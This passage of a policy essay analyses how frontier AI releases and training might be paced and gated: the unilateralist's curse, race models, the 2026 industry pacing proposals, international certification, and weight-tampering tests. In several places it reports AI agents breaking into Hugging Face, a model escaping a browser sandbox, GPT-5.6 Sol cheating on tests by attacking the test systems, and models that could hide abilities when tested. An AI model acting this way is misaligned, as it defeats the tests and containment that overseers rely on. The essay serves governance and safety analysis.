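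Delayed release does least for people whose main worry is concentrated power, because a company trying to compete with the newest model may lose a great deal by using last year's. A clinic that summarises patient records loses little by doing the same.

The right delay before release also depends on the type of danger. A model can trail the leading models overall but come close to them in a dangerous skill, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did in biology. Seger and colleagues would allow a risky model's release once society's defences have improved enough, which is likely to take much longer for pandemics than for software flaws. A binding promise to publish every model after, say, 18 months would answer Bostrom's objection to reversible openness, but it would force developers to publish models that were still dangerous.

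None of these routes gives the public much say in what companies build. Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, regulation by elected governments, or a "golden share" that can outvote all the others. A trust would hold that share, and a representative sample of the public could govern the trust. Anthropic's founders have already arranged something similar for themselves, so the legal arrangement is workable. Persuading founders to give that share to anyone else would be harder.

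## Why one company or country cannot settle the matter alone

Even if a public trust held the deciding vote at Anthropic, it would control only Anthropic's models. OpenAI, Google or Z.ai could release something similar the next day. One student decided not to publish a copy of GPT-2, but this made little difference because another group published theirs.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a step that affects the rest, and each estimates its value with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see this and hold back, but a single actor who is too optimistic can still take it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did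 so thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous release safe, and their errors are independent. They all get it right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1, that is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

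The curse is worst for moderately harmful releases. Bostrom and colleagues assume that actors' errors in estimating a release's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the true value is −2, that chance is only about 11%, even with five actors.

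Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of at least one making a mistake would stay at 10%, the same as for a single developer. If they shared a single judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25%.

Everyone in this model is also altruistic, but a company that earns money from a release has a reason to believe it is safe, which raises p for all such companies at once. If p is 0.2, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five companies will release.

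The risk that one developer will release a model the others would withhold, known as the unilateralist's curse, depends on how many developers have such a model, and that number changes over time. Anthropic had few rivals to worry about when it first restricted Mythos Preview, but more developers reach the same capability every few months. The curse also matters more for open weights than for hosted access. A company can withdraw hosted access, but the first developer to publish open weights makes the decision for everyone.

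### Deferring to the group

One remedy is for each actor to be more cautious than it would be alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how good an action should look before anyone takes it, using an example where the values of possible actions also follow a bell curve around zero. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four.

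Another proposal is a majority vote, which the losers would obey without having to change their minds. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974 when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. But AI companies have far more money at stake, and a vote cannot stop a developer that ignores the result.

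National laws can stop developers within a country from acting alone, but they don't stop countries from doing so. If each country decides for itself whether its companies may publish a dangerous model, a single country that allows it can make the model available in all the others.

Some people have done a lot of good by ignoring what their peers thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. I think the example supports protecting employees who reveal a safety problem much more than letting any one developer publish dangerous weights.

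### When everyone has a veto

The same formula applies when any one actor can block a release. If each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial release harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. With ten actors, it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

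Requiring unanimous international approval would therefore prevent nearly all dangerous releases, but also many good ones. With five independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, different rules give these results:

| Rule | A dangerous release goes ahead | A beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
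| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimous approval works much worse as more countries join. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto and each independently blocked 1% of beneficial releases by mistake, together they would block 86% of them. Some countries would also use the veto to bargain or to hold back a foreign competitor.

Countries can vote again the year after a wrongful veto. That is a good reason to require more than a simple majority for open weights, but a weaker reason to require it for hosted access. If all five judges rely on the same flawed test, a dangerous release goes ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table, so it helps to have judges who test models in different ways.

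### A race with fewer precautions

Rivals can make each other less safe even before anyone releases a model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

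In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But there is also a cost of ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and now has a slightly more dangerous AI. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

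se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if μ is at least en. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). These safety choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own.

When e is 1 and μ is 2, the formulas for different levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
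|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity (e) between them. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Information often makes things worse because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it can be more careful when its lead is larger.

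These percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all teams, and a direct trade-off between speed and safety. In reality, companies release one model after another, and some safety work also makes products better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies can instead compete to be safer, because when job candidates choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, its rivals become more interested in adopting that practice. That probably happens with practices that are easy to adopt. Recruitment alone seems less likely to persuade a company to give up a year's lead.

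### Would laboratories hold back if others did?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone. This could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does better by racing whatever the others do, or an assurance game, in which each would rather hold back if it were sure the others would too.

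The difference is easiest to see with invented payoffs for one of two laboratories:

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a laboratory should hold back if it thinks the other laboratory is more than 50% likely to do the same. Reliable information about what the other is doing may be enough to stop the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory gains 1 by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back, so it needs another incentive to hold back, such as a fine larger than 1 or the prospect of retaliation.

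Public statements in favor of slowing down can't show which game the laboratories are playing, because even a company in a prisoner's dilemma would like its rivals to slow down. Actions that could set a company back are better evidence. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks after the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for anyone else to stop, which suggests that fear of a disaster can outweigh the wish to win, at least for a while.

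### What the laboratories' staff and leaders asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a pause. The Decoder reports that they thought every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

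More than 1,300 people had signed the statement by early August. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The four companies with the most signatures were Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62), none of which is Chinese. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

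Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities, though without halting training or technical progress. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

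1. **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators get the kind of access employees have, and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

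Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The second step may require government help, because some of the coordination Amodei wants is legally difficult for competitors. In November he added an outline for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

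Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the timing of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that applied equally to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead. But Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concludes that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

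In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed "common limits" on development on 22 November. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. He did say he expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

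Log-perplexity is the average, over many pieces of text, of −log p, the quantity that training reduces. A lower figure means better predictions. If Pachocki uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 50%.

This limit would be awkward to apply across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, so they get a lower perplexity per piece without predicting text any better. Companies could largely solve this by measuring perplexity per character on the same text. Training that comes after the model has learned to predict text is harder to account for. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to such training, so a limit on the original model's perplexity would have missed it. Pachocki,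 however, wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

He also published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they help competitors see where the company stands. In the race model, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy makes agreements harder. Companies can't agree on a limit if nobody knows how close anyone is to it. Publishing the figures makes more sense if an agreement is likely to follow.

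### Slower research or later release

After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a very different policy from slowing research. If a company trained models as quickly as before but released each one six months later, the public would see the same rate of progress with a six-month delay. Meanwhile, the company could use its stronger, unreleased models to build the next ones.

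Releasing a model later gives defenders time to prepare for misuse, but it doesn't give researchers more time to understand the model before its successor arrives. Slower development does, which is why people who fear losing control of AI tend to prefer it. So AI Futures Project defines pacing by when developers build AI above a given capability level, not by when they release it.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should have the authority to intervene in the deployment of systems that pose significant risks. His September proposal also covers development, so it could slow work on models that a company never intends to sell. It is also much harder to enforce, since outsiders can usually see a release but not a training run.

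### The argument from competition with China

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The argument is that if American companies hold back, Chinese ones will take the lead, and the world will get equally dangerous AI under worse control. Amodei accepts much of this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to slow down only in ways that don't let China overtake, and he again calls for chip controls and action against distillation, which would also help his company.

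A country that slows down by itself can delay its work by only about as long as its lead before others catch up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers catch up after 12 months, by which time the Americans have done six months' less work than they otherwise would have. If the Americans slow down by only a quarter, the others take 24 months to catch up, but the total delay is still six months.

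Testers put GLM-5.3 four to seven months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". If the American lead in general ability is similar, the United States couldn't safely gain that much time on its own, which supports his case for coordination.

The real American lead could be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, since no other country can currently produce a frontier model. A slowdown would be easier to achieve alone if Chinese developers depended on copying American models through distillation, because they would then have less to copy. But distillation is probably not the only reason they are close behind, so they would probably slow down somewhat but not stop.

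The argument is weaker against delaying release than against slowing development. An American company that withholds a model keeps its technical lead, and the government can still use the model for defence, but the company loses customers. If it withholds the model for longer than Chinese developers take to match it, the best model available to the public may be a Chinese one with weaker safeguards. That is a serious commercial problem, but it doesn't give China military superiority.

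It is also unclear how much harm a Chinese lead would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

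In the race model, this is partly a disagreement about enmity, e. People who consider a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster will accept much more risk to prevent that success, and if both countries think this way, the race becomes more dangerous for both. But the model also gives Amodei some support, because chip controls could increase the American lead, Δ, and a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The controls might also increase enmity, which would cancel some of that benefit.

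Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. This is some evidence that China would refuse to slow down, but Amodei had also called for denying China chips, which may explain some of the hostility. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger", and would begin with what both countries stand to lose.

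There has been some cooperation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their September talks. That month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is not an agreement to slow down, but it could help each government learn whether the other is equally worried. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes wait for safety testing, though only briefly and on its own terms.

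The American government hasn't offered China a mutual slowdown, so China hasn't had the chance to refuse one. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies mainly on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Chinese officials who doubt that Washington would restrain American companies have at least as much evidence as Americans who doubt that Beijing would restrain Chinese ones.

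## What a global standard would test and require

A global standard is a set of tests, thresholds and duties that several countries, including the main AI powers, apply to the same class of models. None exists yet for frontier models. Even if the United States and China each believed the other would restrain its companies, they would still have to agree on which models to test, which results are too dangerous, and how to catch a country that cheats.

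### Standards, laws, treaties and company policies

A technical standard describes how to do or measure something, and doesn't bind anyone by itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI, but doesn't limit how dangerous a model it may publish. A national law can force companies to follow a standard, but only companies within that country's jurisdiction. A treaty binds governments, which usually have to pass their own laws before it affects companies. A company's own policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it.

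*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) compares ten instruments for governing AI, from the EU's AI Act to a Microsoft toolkit. A global standard for releases would have to combine several kinds of instrument. Engineers would agree on how to test whether a model can write exploits, national laws would bar companies from publishing a model that fails the test, and a treaty or trade agreement would commit countries to enforcing those laws.

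Company policies can't replace a global standard because companies set different limits. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index that July. The index doesn't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to compare them.

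### What a release gate has to specify

A release gate is a rule that allows wider access to a model only after the model meets stated conditions. Whoever writes the rule must first decide which models it covers. Computing power is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests requiring a licence for frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations.

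That line would soon be in the wrong place. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C × 10^(−t/2)

A capability that took 10^24 operations in 2023 would take 10^22 in 2027. A limit on computing power would also have applied almost identically to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, since Z.ai built both on the same base model.

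*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers open-weight models whose capabilities in risky areas approach those of the most advanced models. It would have a model retested after any material change to its training, its tools or the form of its release. A regulator could use computing power to decide which developers must report to it, and capabilities to decide what happens next.

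The framework comes from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. But it leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. This omission is questionable, because an agent that ignores its instructions is harder to stop if its developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

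A global standard would also need a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This is clearer than "dangerous", but honest testers could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

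Tse and colleagues ask where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, then weigh the answers against society's ability to withstand the harm. They don't set a numerical threshold. This approach makes sense within one country but is awkward for a global standard, because published weights also reach countries with older software and weaker hospitals than the country that approved them. A global threshold would have to account for the less prepared countries.

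A global standard also has to specify which safeguards a developer needs after its model crosses a threshold, and who judges them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of them answer to a company that earns money from releasing the model. Under a public standard, a regulator would make the final decision.

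Regulators also make mistakes, so the approval process needs a way to appeal decisions. A developer whose model fails should be able to have different testers repeat the tests. People who think a regulator has approved a dangerous model also need a chance to object, and for open weights this must happen before publication. A 30-day waiting period after approval would give outside experts time to challenge the result.

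### Testing weights as attackers could change them

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of Heron, an invented model. The developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and taught Heron to refuse requests for exploits. Testers give several models the same 100 private exploit-writing tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Heron, as the developer would publish it | 3 |
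| Heron, after testers remove its refusals and train it further | 41 |
| The best existing open-weight model, after the same treatment | 18 |
| The best closed model, without its safeguards | 45 |

A regulator would be careless to approve the release based on the first row alone, because 3 is only a lower bound on what people could do with Heron. Anyone who downloads the model can modify it. Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to have full access to the weights and to try the changes an attacker might make, such as fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another one.

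These changes can be easy to make. An attacker doesn't need to collect harmful examples for fine-tuning, because the model can generate them. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but researchers have undone the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for ordinary work.

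Most attackers can download a copy that someone else has altered, so testers should assume that attackers have the skills and budget of the most capable group likely to share its work. Testers should also use the full-sized model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capabilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size.

If the developer sold only hosted access to Heron, a regulator could reasonably test it with its filters and monitoring switched on. Tse and colleagues accept this difference and recommend stricter capability thresholds for open weights. Their recommendation is more credible because it goes against Z.ai's commercial interest.

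### From test results to a decision

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Özcan and colleagues describe similar tiers, from open download for most models to no release.

| Zone | What the developer may do | Closest tier in *Beyond the Binary* |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems | Open download |
| Yellow | Release in stages, offer hosted access, or restrict the weights to approved users | Downloads for credentialed researchers, or use in a sandbox without the weights |
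| Red | Suspend the release until a new assessment | No release |

Heron can't be in the green zone, which requires the risk to be broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards. The modified Heron completes more than twice as many exploits as the best model that attackers can already download. If it doesn't cross a red line, it belongs in the yellow zone. The developer could sell hosted access and let approved researchers study the model in a sandbox, though giving the researchers the weights would risk a leak.

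The developer could later justify publishing Heron's weights if it trained a new version without the dangerous skills, or if defenders used the hosted version to find and fix the flaws that Heron can exploit. Better refusals would help little, since attackers could remove them. Heron would also look less dangerous if a rival published an equally capable model. Because the baseline set by published models keeps rising, Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

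Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, though it is praising its own decision. The framework doesn't specify how much added risk is acceptable, so it isn't clear which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in. Two regulators could apply the framework in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

### Certifying countries

A country could adopt an excellent gate and still face dangerous models from abroad. Trager and colleagues propose a way to bind other countries, modelled on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering:

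1. The leading AI countries set up national regulators and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of countries creates an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with those regulators.
3. The organisation certifies countries, rather than companies or models. It checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can actually enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
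5. Members also refuse to export advanced chips, and other things needed to build AI, to those countries.

National regulators would issue the licences. Developers would need one to train a frontier model, as would companies training models above a certain size and anyone running a large data centre. Data centres couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed companies, so developers would find it hard to avoid the rules by training models in secret. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

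The thresholds need to be consistent with each other. Trager and colleagues suggest more than 1,000 advanced chips as a possible threshold for data centres. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. A data centre with 500 chips could do the same in 58 days without needing a licence, and faster chips would shorten that time.

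The trade restrictions are meant to make membership worthwhile. Suppose a country's AI companies could sell $100 billion a year abroad, and complying with the standard would cost them $20 billion. Joining pays once members account for more than a fifth of those foreign sales, and each new member raises the cost of staying out. Exclusion would do less harm to a country with a huge home market, such as the United States or China.

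Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a country must adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. Countries often leave punishing violators to others, because it is costly and they benefit no matter who does it. Under this version, a member that stopped enforcing the rules would risk losing its own certificate. But if one large market left, others might follow.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are more likely to achieve their aims. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the international recommendations on money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Countries may have had other reasons to comply, but the fear of losing access to foreign banks probably helped.

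Import restrictions would work much better for hosted services and finished products than for open weights. If a developer in an uncertified country publishes a model's weights, member countries can forbid their companies to build products with it, but a criminal can still download it. Chip restrictions would have to stop such models from being trained, which becomes harder as training requires less computing power.

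Countries might also join for the benefits. Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would develop advanced AI or share access to it. This offer could persuade a poor country that gets little from the AI trade more effectively than a threat to block its exports. However, the partnership would have to avoid spreading the dangerous capabilities that the standard was meant to control.

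### Aviation, nuclear inspection and the Baruch Plan

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It can't ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country's oversight falls short of the international standards. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded the agency, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft and navigation account for much of this improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits achieved.

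The comparison with aviation fails because border officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, but people can copy a model's weights across a border in minutes. Aviation regulators also know a great deal about why aircraft crash, whereas AI regulators would be setting limits for abilities nobody has seen before, in models that an attacker can modify after inspection.

Nuclear inspection deals with a danger closer to the one people fear from AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. It reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement so that the leading AI countries would take part.

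Inspectors can account for nuclear material by measuring it, but AI has no equivalent material to measure once a model exists. Advanced chips are the closest substitute, and tracking them only helps detect large training runs. The non-proliferation treaty also has inspectors check countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI standard would most need to cover the countries with the strongest models. The United States and China would therefore have to accept outside scrutiny of their leading companies, and each would worry about losing secrets to the other.

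The Baruch Plan shows what can happen when the leading country asks its rival to accept controls first. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from mining onward, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

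The same objection would apply if the United States asked China to accept inspections but kept its own lead and its restrictions on chips. A better plan would have both countries take small steps at the same time, such as exchanging test methods before allowing inspections.

Unlike the 1946 plan, an AI release standard needn't transfer ownership of anything to an international body, and companies in both countries would gain from selling certified products abroad. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly to give up in 1946. Its lead in AI may be only a few months, so it has less to offer.

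### Gates on training

A check required only before release wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the company was only testing them. Trager and colleagues want rules to cover development as well as deployment. Training takes far more computing power than running a finished model, so regulators have fewer places to watch. Stopping a model before it is trained also prevents it from leaking.

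The best-known proposal to restrict AI training is the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. According to the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, more than 30,000 people signed it and the laboratories ignored it. The letter called for shared safety protocols but didn't specify tests developers would have to pass before resuming. If nobody had agreed on such tests by the end of the pause in September, the laboratories would have had no clear way to tell whether it was safe to continue.

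In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass people in nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Signatories included AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In September 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

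These conditions make more sense than a fixed number of months, since safety research may take much more or much less time than anyone expects. But it is hard to know where such a ban should begin. A test can show that a system is superintelligent only after the developer has built it, so an enforceable ban would need to stop training earlier, perhaps at a limit on computing power or when AI begins to automate most AI research. That would also prohibit some systems that would have been harmless.

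Company thresholds are less ambitious, but OpenAI has used one. On 7 August 2026, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. The training pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run restarted on 28 August.

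On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. But OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough for release, and planned to make Astra available soon while restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers.

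These precautions were expensive, which suggests they weren't only for publicity, since a company can get that more cheaply. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

But the threshold was only part of the reason for the delay, because the Hugging Face incident also prompted some of it. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face hadn't triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards during development, even though they did serious damage while still in OpenAI's possession. A training gate set at Critical would have come too late to prevent that damage.

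OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards. It restarted its largest run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company told the government about the delay voluntarily. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the central team responsible for these assessments, which OpenAI denied.

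OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, made a different choice, saying its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but the public had no common test to check their claims. Altman called for "shared safety standards" while acting alone. In a letter published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint agreement on pacing, with outsiders verifying that they kept to it.

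Release gates suit dangers that depend on who has access, such as fraud or help with biological weapons. Training gates are better for models that could cause harm while their developers are still testing them. A standard that covered only releases might encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where they would face fewer checks.

### Whether the tests can be trusted

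Critics of release gates point out that tests miss things, and that an official pass could make people less careful. Public tests also become less informative once models have seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on one test of writing exploits, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 more recent flaws in case the model had already seen the originals.

Regulators can deal with some of this by treating an inconclusive result as a failure. OpenAI did something similar when it acted because it couldn't rule out a Critical capability. Treating inconclusive results this way would delay some harmless models, which is easier to justify for open weights than for a hosted service that the developer can withdraw. Imperfect tests can still help. If they catch seven of every ten dangerous models, three get through instead of ten, provided that developers don't drop other precautions.

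A model is harder to test when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test would also have avoided cheating.

With full access to a model's weights, testers can train it to perform as well as it can on dangerous tasks and study its internal workings, which makes it harder for the model to hide its abilities. They can't use the same approach to find out how it would choose to behave when nobody is watching. A regulator therefore shouldn't approve a very capable model just because it behaved well in tests. The developer should also have to show that its monitoring and confinement would limit the damage if the tests were wrong.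 A developer can't promise this for weights that other people will run, which is another reason to set a stricter capability limit for models released that way.

### Cheating, outdated rules and industry influence

A government might cheat by hiding a training run or asking its regulator to go easy on a national champion. Trager and colleagues' proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by putting it under military control.

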